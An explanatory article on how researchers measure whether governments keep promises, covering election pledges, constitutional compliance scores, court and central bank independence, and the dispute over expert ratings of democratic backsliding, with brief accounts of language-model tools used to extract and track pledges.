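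Voters and researchers often count different statements as promises. In *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?*, Krishnarajan and Jensen (2021) report experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark, who treated a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it. A voter may therefore hear a promise in "respect for families" and feel let down by a government that kept every pledge on a researcher's list. The same voter may also see a half-delivered tax cut as a broken promise, although researchers usually count it as a success.

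Most voters also rely on the news instead of reading manifestos or legislation, according to Mueller, who studied media coverage of campaign promises. Bad news tends to affect people more strongly than good news. According to The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?*, recent research found that this bias leads voters to remember broken pledges better than kept ones.

Voters judge more accurately when researchers ask about specific promises. *Does it Matter if Parties Keep their Promises?* (2019) cites a growing body of research in which voters, taken together, accurately judge the fulfilment of such promises. Their pessimism may therefore be mostly about politicians in general. Telling voters whether pledges were kept may not change everyone's view. In *Do Election Pledges Matter?* (2025), Bytzek, Dupont and colleagues gave some of their 841 participants information about kept or broken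 pledges. News of kept pledges raised trust in the government and news of broken ones lowered it, but only among people who were already satisfied with the government or who thought keeping pledges mattered.

### Promises that depend on the world economy

Some governments fail to keep specific promises because they do not control the result. British Conservatives promised to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands", a target anyone could check against official figures. Thomson and Schneider (2026) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* that EU rules on free movement, employers' demand for workers and events abroad kept the number high.

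They tested whether such constraints matter more widely, using 7,770 promises by parties that went on to govern in the same 12 countries. They measured globalisation with an index that combines actual flows of trade and investment with the rules that govern them. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) was associated with 38% lower odds that a party would keep a promise. In their model, a party would keep about 81% of its promises in a country two standard deviations below the average level of globalisation, but only 50% in a country one standard deviation above it. Actual flows mattered more than legal openness, and left-wing parties were more affected than right-wing ones.

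Parties did not make fewer promises when their economies were more open, which is further evidence that they do not simply promise what is easy. Overall pledge-keeping has not clearly declined over the decades, even though globalisation rose. If the estimate is right, other changes must have offset the effect of globalisation. The result is a correlation from 12 democracies, and globalisation may have risen alongside other pressures on governments.

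A pledge score records whether a government kept its word, not whether it had a good reason to break it. Australia's Labor Party, for example, promised before the 2022 election to keep tax cuts that the previous government had legislated. In January 2024, after a sharp rise in the cost of living, it roughly halved the cut for high earners and gave the money to people on lower and middle incomes. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed the lasting effects of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, while opponents questioned whether voters could trust him.

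### Handing the work to language models

Pledge research takes a lot of skilled labour, and researchers now use language models for parts of it. To find commitments, Vestergaard had people code 65,630 short passages from manifestos and used most of them to train a model, which then coded 330,850 passages from 11 countries. The model's F1 score was at least 0.88. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that the system flags. Arnold and colleagues also used AI, cross-checked by human coders, to extract more than 10,000 pledges from 29 Welsh manifestos.

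Finding out what happened after a pledge is a different task, because evidence appears over several years and in many places. *PledgeTracker* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), built with the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, starts with a pledge that a person has already identified. It searches the web, uses a language model to write follow-up questions based on what it finds, and searches again. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, extracts events and their dates from the articles, then filters out events that give only background. The system arranges the rest in a timeline with links to the sources. People then judge whether the pledge has been kept.

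Between June and September 2025, two Full Fact fact-checkers tried it on 68 pledges from the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto. They judged 152 of the 513 events it had extracted to be useful. The reported precision of 0.764 and recall of 0.553 imply that the filter kept about 110 events, of which 84 were useful, and discarded the other 68 useful ones. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum:

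F1 = (2 × 0.764 × 0.553) ÷ (0.764 + 0.553) ≈ 0.64

This figure overstates recall because it leaves out useful events that the system never extracted. The two fact-checkers were also co-authors of the paper. Still, the tool alerted them to a little-reported High Court ruling against families who had challenged the government's tax on private school fees, and they updated Full Fact's page on that pledge. They also found that some event descriptions did not match the source, which is why the links matter. The trial used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to how well current models would do.

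Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, also had a model do part of the judging. It extracted promises from Greek ministers' speeches, compared them with the text of three laws and labelled each promise fulfilled, deferred or contradicted. The most common label was deferred, meaning that the law left the matter to a later ministerial decision. Experts have not yet checked the labels, and the transcripts date from 2025 but the laws from 2016 to 2021. The results are therefore better evidence of how the laws were written than of whether ministers kept their promises. Deferral is still a useful category for pledge researchers, because a law that only authorises a minister to act can be mistaken for a kept promise if nobody checks whether the minister issued the decision.

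## Scoring the gap between legal text and practice

Researchers can score a constitution much as they score a manifesto, by listing its promises and checking what happened to each one. Many constitutions share promises, such as a ban on torture, which makes countries easier to compare. Constitutional promises have no deadline, so researchers can score them every year and see when practice changed. Rights that a constitution leaves out are harder to handle. Violating them breaks no constitutional promise, but if researchers therefore ignore them, a dictatorship whose constitution lists few rights may look law-abiding.

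### Sham constitutions

In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights written in constitutions with governments' practice. They recorded which of 15 rights appeared in each of 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010. The rights included personal protections such as a fair trial, political freedoms such as the vote, and social rights such as education. Most of their evidence on practice came from the CIRI Human Rights Data Project, which covers 1981 to 2010.

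A country earns up to one point for each right its constitution promises, depending on how well the government respects that right. The score is the share of promised rights that the government upholds:

score = points earned on promised rights ÷ number of promised rights

Suppose a constitution promises ten rights. If the government fully respects four of them, half-respects two and violates the other four, it earns five points out of ten, a score of 0.5. Law and Versteeg called this a measure of constitutional underperformance, although a higher number means a better record.

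Law described the first version of the study in a 2012 I-CONnect blog post, *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"*. Sudan scored worst, followed closely by Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the worst 25, even though a law lecturer in Kampala had just called its constitution a farce. In the published article, Russia ranked fifth from the bottom, while Slovenia and the Czech Republic had the third- and fourth-strongest constitutions in the world. All three countries adopted broad lists of civil and political rights after communist rule collapsed, so their different rankings came mostly from practice.

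The lowest scores go to governments that promise many rights and violate them. As Law pointed out in the same post, countries that promise little do not score too badly, however they behave. Some dictatorships promise little, and *Constitutional Variation among Strains of Authoritarianism* (Law and Versteeg 2014) calls their constitutions candid. Saudi Arabia's requires the media to "employ courteous language" and to follow state regulations. The first Soviet constitution committed the state to taking rights away from anyone who used them against the revolution, and it described Soviet practice more accurately than the 1936 constitution did.

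Law and Versteeg compared regimes between 1981 and 2008 and found that monarchies and military regimes were more likely than civilian or party-based dictatorships to write candid constitutions, and less likely to adopt sham ones. The pattern held after they controlled for economic development, region and civil war. They suggest that kings can rely on tradition and generals on force, while civilian dictators depend more on ideological appeal at home and acceptance abroad. A candid constitution can also help a ruling group divide power among its members and settle disputes, whereas a sham one may give opponents a text to rally around. The statistics support the pattern better than the explanation, because they cannot show why a given ruler chose a particular text.

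### The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database

Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023), in *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*, measured compliance with 14 constitutional rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. They wanted to avoid some of the improvisation in Law and Versteeg's earlier scores. Law and Versteeg had needed five sources on practice and had to decide, for example, how high life expectancy must be to show that a government was honouring a right to health. Such a measure makes it hard to tell a broken promise from poverty. The newer database leaves out social rights and takes all its evidence on practice from one source.

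Gutmann and colleagues first establish what each constitution promises, using the Comparative Constitutions Project, whose staff read English translations of national constitutions going back to 1789. Two people code each constitution independently, and a third resolves their disagreements.

The second step is to find out what governments did, for which the database uses ratings by country specialists from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that measures political institutions around the world. Most of V-Dem's questions offer five answers, ranked from the worst practice to the best. Gutmann and colleagues treat a rule as kept if the country falls in the top two categories, and as broken otherwise. The table shows four of the 14 rules.

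| Rule | Promised if the constitution... | Kept if... |
|---|---|---|
| Free media | bans censorship or guarantees a free press | any censorship is indirect and limited to especially sensitive issues, and harassment of journalists is rare and punished |
| Freedom of assembly | guarantees it | officials generally allow peaceful assemblies and only rarely deny the right arbitrarily |
| Judicial independence | declares the central courts independent | judges in high and lower courts seldom rule merely as the government wishes |
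| No torture | bans torture | torture happens only in a few isolated cases, without top leaders' approval |

One suitable clause establishes a promise, but a government must pass every question about practice to keep it, so rules with more questions are harder to keep. Freedom from torture depends on one question, while equality before the law depends on four. If a government had an independent 80% chance of passing each question, it would keep the torture rule 80% of the time but the equality rule only 41%. In reality the answers tend to be correlated, so the difference is smaller, but researchers should still be careful when comparing rules.

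Some of the thresholds are also debatable. Gutmann and colleagues interpret the second-best category as weaker enforcement without intentional or systematic disregard by the government. But for the repression of civil society groups, that category describes governments that use fines and firings to deter opposition groups, and V-Dem gives Putin's Russia as an example. To count as respecting freedom of association, a government must also pass a question about banning organisations. The right to life has a different problem, because a constitution can establish the promise by banning the death penalty, while the matching question is about political killings. A government that kept executing ordinary criminals despite the ban could still count as keeping its word.

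The third step is to give each rule a score for each year:

- 1 if the constitution promises it and the government keeps it
- 0 if the constitution promises it and the government breaks it
- 0.5 if the constitution does not promise it, whatever the government does

Gutmann and colleagues then sort the rules into four areas: property rights and the rule of law, political rights, civil rights, and basic human rights. Within each area they combine the scores by factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a common pattern behind several measures. A government that keeps a promise to allow opposition parties will usually keep a promise to allow protests, so the scores for those rules tend to rise and fall together. Factor analysis produces a single score that captures as much of this shared variation as possible. It gives more weight to rules that follow the pattern closely than to rules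 that governments keep or break for unrelated reasons, even if both matter equally to citizens.

The overall score is the average of the four areas, rescaled so that the mean across all countries and years is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The Czech Republic and Lithuania had the highest average in the 2010s, at 1.97. Eritrea had the lowest, at −1.73.

These figures come from version 2.0 of the database. The project announced a major update for spring 2024 on its website, *Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*, and the Comparative Constitutions Project's *CCP Data* page lists version 5.0 of the constitutional text data, last modified in February 2025. New versions can correct data for earlier years as well as add recent years, so anyone comparing two studies should check which version each used.

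### Two scores for the same record

The choice between these methods matters most when countries promise different numbers of rules. Suppose country A promises five of the 14 rules and keeps three, while country B promises one and keeps it. The share of promises kept is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 for A and 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 for B.

The database's coding gives a different answer. If we use simple means instead of factor analysis, A gets three points for the promises it kept, none for the two it broke, and half a point for each of the nine rules it never promised. Its total is 7.5 out of 14, or about 0.54. B gets one point for its promise and half a point for each of the other 13 rules, so its total is also 7.5.

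The two countries tie because this average depends only on the number of promises kept minus the number broken:

average = 0.5 + (kept − broken) ÷ 28

The difference is one for both A and B. The same formula gives some odd results:

| Country | Promised | Kept | Broken | Share kept | Average under the database's coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
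| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| D | 14 | 7 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | 0.50 |
| A, after deleting its broken promises | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

For a citizen who wants to know whether to rely on a clause in the constitution, the share of promises kept is the better measure. Clauses in B's constitution are more reliable than clauses in A's. But B's perfect score rests on a single rule. If the government broke it, the share would fall from 1.00 to zero, while the database's average would fall only from 0.54 to 0.46. Gutmann and colleagues also wanted a government that keeps five promises, as C does, to score higher than one that keeps a single promise, as B does. Their coding does this, so it is better for comparing how far governments have bound themselves and then complied. But it gives D, which broke seven promises, the same score as E, which made none.

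Neither score measures how well a government treats people. B could torture prisoners without losing a point if its one promise was about something else. A government can also improve both scores by deleting the promises it breaks, without changing its conduct, as the last row of the table shows. Anyone using either score should therefore also publish the numbers of promises made, kept and broken.

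Subtracting practice from text can hide broken promises, because rights that a government respects without having promised them offset the promises it breaks. In a 2021 study of post-socialist countries, Metelska-Szaniawska added up the protection of seven rights on paper, subtracted their protection in practice and divided by seven. Suppose a constitution promises four of these rights, and the government respects only two of those but also two that the constitution never mentions. Text and practice both add up to four, so the measured gap is zero, the same as for a government that kept all four promises. There was less room for this in the countries she studied, because their constitutions promised most of the seven rights, but it makes the method risky elsewhere.

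In 2019, Dane Mataic and Roger Finke used subtraction to measure the gap between promise and practice in religious freedom. They compared 21 constitutional promises with 65 kinds of restriction, but the items did not match one to one. As Gutmann and colleagues observe, a large gap on this measure does not show that a government violated any particular clause.

### Checking the scores

For most countries the choice of coding makes little difference. When Gutmann and colleagues applied both methods to their own data, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means they move in perfect step and 0 means they are unrelated. But both sets use the same evidence, so errors in it would affect them equally. A comparison with Law and Versteeg's original scores for 2010 is a stronger test, because they coded the constitutions themselves and mostly used other sources on practice. The correlation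 with those scores was 0.77 using Law and Versteeg's coding and 0.71 using the database's.

V-Dem also asks its experts directly whether members of the executive respect the constitution. This general rating correlates at 0.67 with the database's main score and at 0.73 with the share kept, so the two approaches broadly agree, but they often differ on individual countries. Both show compliance falling sharply in Hungary and Poland in the 2010s. The database also shows a dramatic fall in India over that decade, but the general rating does not. For Turkey, the general rating is high from the mid-1980s, while the database's score stays very low until the democratic reforms of the early 2000s.

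The starkest disagreement concerns China, which the general rating places above the United States in 2020. Gutmann and colleagues find this hard to justify. They suspect that experts hold dictatorships to a different standard or have other constitutional rules in mind. The second explanation deserves some weight, because none of the 14 rules covers Communist Party leadership, which China's constitution also provides for and its government certainly upholds. But each expert answering the general question decides what compliance means, and nobody else can see how. Some experts even rated compliance in Algeria before 1962 and Barbados before 1966, when neither was independent or had its own national constitution. The narrower questions are better for checking promises, because a reader can trace a low score to a particular rule.

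Democracies comply much more than other regimes. Compliance has a correlation of 0.72 with democracy, compared with only 0.26 with income per person. Part of the link with democracy is built into the measure, since free media and opposition parties are part of what makes a country democratic.

Some constitutional clauses are also associated with higher compliance. Gutmann and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, adjusting for worldwide trends and the number of rules promised. Compliance was about 0.47 standard deviations higher when the constitution allowed a head of state or government to be dismissed for violating it. The estimate for requiring office holders to swear an oath to the constitution was 0.07, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

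This fits the difference between low-risk and high-risk commitments, because a leader risks almost nothing by swearing an oath but could lose office under a dismissal clause. The contrast is less certain than the two estimates suggest. With the usual margin of error, the estimates range from about −0.20 to 0.35 for oaths and from 0.16 to 0.77 for dismissal, so they overlap. Countries may also adopt dismissal clauses when their governments are already becoming more law-abiding.

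Two later studies examined what happens after a country adopts a new constitution. *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*, by Metelska-Szaniawska, Gutmann and Voigt, found that compliance rose after countries adopted new constitutions, even though these tended to constrain the government more. Amendments had no significant effect. But evidence from Chilton and Versteeg (2025), including data from 1946 to 2018 and a case study of Russia's 1993 constitution, suggests that new constitutions with many rights lead to worse protection in practice than those with fewer.

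Both findings can be true, because compliance may improve after new constitutions in general even if constitutions with long lists of rights do worse than those with short ones. The studies also measure different things, since a government can comply fully with a short constitution and still protect few rights. Across the database, the number of rules promised has almost no correlation with compliance (0.15). Any improvement after a new constitution may not be due to the text itself, because new constitutions often arrive with new governments.

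### Courts and central banks

Researchers can measure a single institution in more detail. The compliance database records only whether a constitution declares the courts independent, but a government can pressure judges in many ways. In *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003), the economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt built two indices for countries' highest courts.

The legal index of judicial independence covers rules such as how judges are appointed, how long they serve and whether anyone can cut their pay. The practice index includes whether judges served their full terms, whether their real incomes or the court's budget fell, and whether other branches of government carried out the court's decisions. Under the PRI, Mexico's Supreme Court judges had life tenure only on paper, so the court would have scored well for tenure on the legal index and badly on the practice index.

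Feld and Voigt found that economic growth across 57 countries was associated with judicial independence in practice but not in law. A researcher who had read only the statutes might have concluded that independent courts made no difference to growth. However, an obedient court can look independent on the practice index, because judges who always rule for the government have little reason to fear removal or pay cuts.

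Central banks have a similar pair of measures. An independent central bank can refuse politicians who want low interest rates before an election or cheap loans for the government. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti measured this independence in 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They scored central bank laws from 0 to 1 on the governor's appointment and dismissal, control over policy, the bank's objectives and limits on lending to the government. The lending limits made up half of the score.

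The measure of practice was how often the central bank governor changed. A country that replaces its governor every five years has a turnover rate of 0.2 a year. Argentina's rate between 1950 and 1989 was 0.93, so the average governor lasted about 13 months. In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no such relationship with inflation, but countries that changed governors more frequently had higher inflation.

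A legal score of 0.6 and a turnover rate of 0.4 are in different units, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. A researcher can still measure part of the gap by comparing the legal term with governors' actual time in office. If the law provides for six years and a country has eight governors in 20 years, the average governor serves 2.5 years, less than half the legal term.

Turnover is also an imperfect measure of political control. A governor may last for decades by doing whatever the finance minister asks, or lose the job because inflation was already high. Some leave because they are ill or have found better-paid work. In *Political Influence on the Central Bank* (1995), Cukierman and Webb therefore looked at how often a new governor arrived within six months of a political transition. Frequent replacements around transitions are stronger evidence of political control than high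 turnover alone.

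## Measuring practice with expert ratings and countable events

Countable indicators are measures built from recorded events. One example is how often a country replaces its central bank governor, which anyone can work out from a list of dates. No register records how often editors drop a story for fear of the government, so researchers usually measure that with expert ratings, which are scores that country or subject specialists give in answer to a fixed question about practice.

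These two kinds of evidence have led to different conclusions about whether the world has become less democratic. The best-known expert ratings show a decline in the global average since 2012 or earlier. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), found little sign of decline in countable events and suggested that experts might simply have become more pessimistic.

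### How V-Dem turns answers into scores

V-Dem, whose ratings are also used in the constitutional compliance scores, has drawn on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, according to Nord, Altman and colleagues in *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). Most of V-Dem's questions are narrow, such as how much violence accompanied an election. A broader one asks whether a national election was free and fair overall. On its five-point scale, 0 means the official results had little to do with what voters wanted, and 4 means any errors were largely unintentional and made no significant difference.

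Usually between five and ten experts answer each question for a given country and year. They often disagree, typically by almost one point on a scale from 0 to 4. Averaging their answers would be unfair, because different experts rate different countries, and a country could score badly just because its experts were strict. V-Dem therefore estimates each country's level of practice and each expert's habits together. In a slightly rearranged form, its model gives the probability that an expert chooses answer *k*:

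P(y = k) = Φ[b(tₖ − z)] − Φ[b(tₖ₋₁ − z)]

- *y* is the expert's answer, and *k* is one of the possible answers, here 0 to 4.
- *z* is the true level of practice in that country and year. Nobody observes it, but it is the same for every expert who rates that case.
- *tₖ* is the expert's own threshold between answer *k* and the next one up. A strict expert has higher thresholds than a lenient one. The lowest answer has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit.
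- *b* is the expert's reliability. The higher it is, the less random error their answers contain.
- Φ gives the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below the number in brackets.

Suppose Ana is lenient and Ben is strict:

| Answer | Levels for which Ana tends to use it | Levels for which Ben tends to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below −2 | Below −1 |
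| 1 | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | Above 1 | Above 2 |

Ana rates one country and Ben rates another, and the true level in both is 0.5. Ana's most likely answer is 3 and Ben's is 2. If both have a reliability of 1, each answer has a probability of Φ(0.5) − Φ(−0.5), or about 38%. At a reliability of 3, that probability rises to 87%. Ana's country scores higher on the raw answers, but once the model has estimated both raters' thresholds, her 3 and his 2 are evidence of the same level.

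To estimate those thresholds, the model needs cases that several experts have rated. Some of this overlap comes from experts who rate more than one country. V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries that many experts rate on the same scale. One might describe an election in which everyone could vote but officials in two provinces lost several thousand ballots. If Ana gives it a 3 and Ben gives it a 2, they cannot be relying on different facts, because both read the same text. If Ana is about one point higher on other vignettes too, the model can attribute the difference to her thresholds and put both experts' ratings on a common scale, without establishing which of them is right.

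The model also gives less weight to experts whose answers move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'. V-Dem publishes a margin of uncertainty with each estimate, and the margin is generally wider where experts disagree more. It combines the estimates into indices from 0 to 1. The electoral democracy index covers voting rights, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The liberal democracy index adds checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law.

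Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, uses a simpler method. For *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), its staff and outside analysts scored 195 countries and 13 territories from 0 to 4 on each of 25 indicators, for a maximum of 100 points. They agree on each score through discussion instead of estimating how strict each analyst is.

V-Dem's model assumes that each expert's thresholds stay the same over time, a weakness that became central to the dispute. If Ana, Ben and all their colleagues became half a point stricter in 2016, the estimated level of democracy would fall even if nothing had changed in any country.

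### What Little and Meng counted

Leaders who ban rival parties, control the press or pack the election commission usually want to stay in power. Little and Meng reasoned that if more of them were succeeding, governing parties should be losing fewer elections. They looked for this and related changes in events that can be recorded with little judgment. Most of their data ran to 2020 or 2021.

| Indicator | Trend |
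|---|---|
| Governing party loses an election | No clear trend since about 2000 |
| Winners' share of votes or seats | Generally falling since 1980 |
| Opposition parties can compete and voters have a choice | Large rise in the 1990s, then stable |
| Constitutional term limits and rules for succession and dismissal | Stable or rising slightly |
| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | No clear trend |
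| Journalists jailed for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

The term-limit data covered 234 occasions when a leader reached the end of a term and could not legally run again. Leaders seriously tried to stay on in 60 of them and succeeded in 34. Little and Meng also combined 12 indicators into an index, leaving out the data on journalists and on attempts to evade term limits. The index generally kept rising slowly after 2000, while the V-Dem and Freedom House averages declined modestly. When they weighted countries by population, their index also fell from about 2018, but much of the fall came from India and China. They did not deny that individual countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, had become less democratic.

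A steady rate of election defeats does not prove that elections stayed equally fair. Suppose that in fair elections voters would have removed 30% of governments in one decade and 40% in the next, because they had grown unhappier. If censorship and cheating then saved a quarter of the governments that would have lost, 30% would still lose. Little and Meng acknowledged that governments might have become both less popular and more abusive, but they knew of no evidence for it.

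One of their two explanations for the difference between the ratings and the counts is that experts may have become more pessimistic, because news coverage and academic writing about democratic backsliding grew rapidly in the 2010s. An expert who reads a lot about democratic decline elsewhere may judge the same behaviour at home more harshly. In their model, the change in the average score equals the real change plus any change in the bias that experts share.

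Leaders may also have replaced blatant abuses with subtler ones that experts notice but event counts don't capture. Little and Meng doubted that this fully explained the gap. If leaders had become better at subtle manipulation, they should have been winning more often. If they had turned to it because blatant abuse had become riskier, there should have been less abuse overall. Little and Meng thought experts' pessimism probably explained at least part of the gap, though both explanations could be true.

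### The judgments behind a count

Leading members of the V-Dem project, including Knutsen and Marquardt, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that counting requires judgment too. In the election dataset behind several of Little and Meng's indicators, two people coding the same election agreed between 58% and 98% of the time, depending on the question, with an average of 83%. Even a party's share of seats can depend on how the coder treats independents.

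A measure can also be repeatable but useless. Coders would all agree on whether a country's official name includes "democratic", but that wouldn't identify democracies, since North Korea's official name includes the word.

Knutsen and colleagues found odd results when they applied Little and Meng's combined index to single countries. China had a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because only four indicators covered it and all four were easy to satisfy. Turkey received its highest score in 1980, when the army seized power. Overall, at least a quarter of the indicators were missing in 43% of country-years, and the gaps were more common where V-Dem's scores were falling.

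Little and Meng had warned that the index was meant only to summarise global trends, not to score countries. That is a fair answer to the examples of China and Turkey, but not to the missing data, because gaps concentrated in declining countries can also hide a global decline. But they had found no clear fall in election defeats since the mid-2000s when they looked at democracies alone.

### Testing the experts for pessimism

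Uniform pessimism among V-Dem's experts is unlikely to explain the declines in its scores, because it would have lowered most countries' scores a little. Knutsen and colleagues found that only 32 countries clearly declined on the electoral index between 2012 and 2022, while 11 clearly improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. The declines also varied by area. Scores for censorship and the repression of civil society often fell, but those for vote buying seldom did. But experts could still have become harsher in judging only ambiguous events.

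They also checked whether experts had gone back and lowered their earlier scores, as V-Dem allows. For each of the 23 questions they examined, fewer than 1.4% of experts had made any changes since 2019, and those changes were not consistently pessimistic. This is weaker evidence, because an expert who has become more pessimistic may never revisit old scores.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with an experiment in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, after asking Little and Meng to comment on the design. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those working on the 2024 update. Most of them (88%) thought that democracy had declined around the world over the previous decade, and experts who were gloomier about the world also tended to be gloomier about their own country. The influence could run either way, since experts may judge the world by the country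 they know best.

To separate the two, the researchers randomly asked about half of the experts about global democracy first, and the rest about their own country first. If thinking about global decline makes experts harsher, those in the first group should have rated their own country's trend lower. They also asked about trends in restaurant quality, which should have little to do with democracy. On a scale where 0 means a substantial decline and 1 a substantial improvement, the averages were:

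| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country first | Global democracy first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global democracy made the experts slightly more negative about restaurants but had no statistically significant effect on how they judged democracy. The interval for democracy includes a drop of up to 0.11, so the experiment does not rule out an effect. A single question is also a mild prompt for people who have been reading about democratic decline for years.

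Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' opinions with their V-Dem ratings from 2012 to 2023. Experts' views about their own country predicted changes in their ratings better than their views about the world did. In a simulation, the typical rating for liberal democracy fell by 0.03 when experts were as pessimistic about the world as those surveyed, and rose by 0.04 when they were equally optimistic. The researchers considered these shifts too small to explain the reported backsliding.

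That conclusion is more convincing for a collapse in one country than for the small decline in the world average. V-Dem's average on the electoral index fell by only 0.037 between 2012 and 2022, so a bias of a few hundredths could matter. The simulation does not show that such a bias existed, because it is based on correlations and the indices are not simple averages of ratings.

### Predicting the ratings from observable facts

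Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, some of them also from V-Dem, estimated what the ratings would have been if experts had kept their old standards. For *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), they collected 26 observable facts, including parties' vote shares, whether governments changed hands and how many people could vote. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict expert-based scores from these facts, then used it to predict scores for 2000 to 2022. The training data all came from before 2000, so talk of backsliding in the 2010s could not have influenced what the model learned.

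The table compares the predictions with the published world averages for V-Dem's electoral index, Freedom House and Polity, an older democracy dataset that ends in 2018. All use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Published: peak | Published: last year | Predicted: peak | Predicted: 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 (2022) | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 (2022) | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 |
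| Polity | 0.710 (2015) | 0.705 (2018) | 0.710 (2016) | 0.688 |

Weitzel and colleagues concluded that global democracy had stalled or, at most, declined modestly. For V-Dem, the average predicted from facts later fell by 0.011, less than a third of the fall in the published average, though most of the published averages were within the predictions' margin of error. The difference was much larger for Freedom House, whose published average fell after 2005 while the predicted average kept rising until 2017. Freedom House had reworded several questions and increased its number of analysts from 14 to 23 for its 2006 edition. Weitzel and colleagues suspected that its standards had changed, and concluded that its ratings were probably unreliable for measuring change over time.

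Their method can miss subtle abuses for the same reason that counting does. It assumes that the link between observable facts and the rest of democracy stayed the same after 2000. If leaders learned to weaken courts and newspapers while elections still looked normal, the predictions would overstate how democratic their countries were. Weitzel and colleagues replied that serious restrictions on the press should eventually help governments win elections, and so show up in the facts the method uses.

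### What Freedom House replied

Gorokhovskaia, a research director at Freedom House, replied to Little and Meng on its behalf in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024). She wrote that Freedom House's data also showed little change in elections, and that most of the decline since 2005 was in freedom of expression, freedom of association and the rule of law, which Little and Meng had barely measured.

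She gave examples of what counts can miss. In Russia, 31 journalists were killed before 2010 and only six afterwards, although press freedom deteriorated severely. In Nicaragua, records showed two journalists murdered since 1993 and two in prison, but not that the government had closed 20 independent news outlets in 2021 and seized newspapers' ink and paper. Freedom House gave the country 0 out of 4 for media freedom in 2022.

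Gorokhovskaia also rejected the idea that analysts score countries by impression. A score can change only after a real event or the end of a gradual process, and only if there is evidence of its effects, so a bill or an announced plan is not enough. This rule is useful for separating declared intentions from practice. But it does not fully answer the worry about changing standards, because analysts still have to decide whether the effects are serious enough to lower the score by a point.

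In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng pointed out that none of their critics disputed the main finding that electoral competition had not declined. They accepted that they had measured only part of democracy, and called for more factual data on civil liberties. But if leaders had weakened people's rights, they would be expected to stay in office longer, and they were not doing so. Perhaps attempts to weaken rights had not generally increased, or perhaps voters had punished the leaders who made them.

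Little and Meng also thought it odd for V-Dem's leaders to play down the difference between facts and judgments when V-Dem itself labels some items as factual and others as expert-coded. They argued that no test available in 2024 directly addressed a bias that all experts shared and that grew over time. They also objected to colleagues who described changes within the margin of error as evidence of decline. The 2025 experiment partly addresses the complaint about testing, and later data have weakened the objection about small changes.

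### The 2026 ratings and the United States

Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's country average for liberal democracy has been significantly below its 2012 peak since 2020. That is a statement about disagreement and random error among experts. It does not exclude a bias that they all share. The size of the decline also depends on how researchers weight countries:

| World average in 2025 | Peak | Decline since the peak | Comparable to the level in |
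|---|---|---|---|
| Each country counts equally | 0.41 (2012) | 10% | 1995 |
| Weighted by population | 0.39 (2003) | 30% | 1978 |
| Weighted by size of economy | 0.60 (2000) | Over 36% | No year in the past five decades |

V-Dem counted 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic and 18 that were becoming more democratic. Its experts no longer saw the damage as entirely outside elections, because the quality of elections was getting worse in 22 countries and better in seven. Little and Meng's figures end too early to show whether countable events changed in the same way.

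Freedom House recorded a 20th consecutive year of decline in global freedom in 2025. Scores fell in 54 countries and rose in 35. But of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005, 76 still had that rating.

The two organisations agree that the United States became less democratic in 2025, but not on how much. V-Dem's liberal democracy index for the country fell from 0.79 in 2023 to about 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. The country's world rank dropped from 20th to 51st in one year, and for the first time in more than 50 years, V-Dem did not classify it as a liberal democracy. Freedom House still rated the country Free but lowered its score from 84 to 81 out of 100, the lowest US score since Freedom House began publishing results on that scale in 2002.

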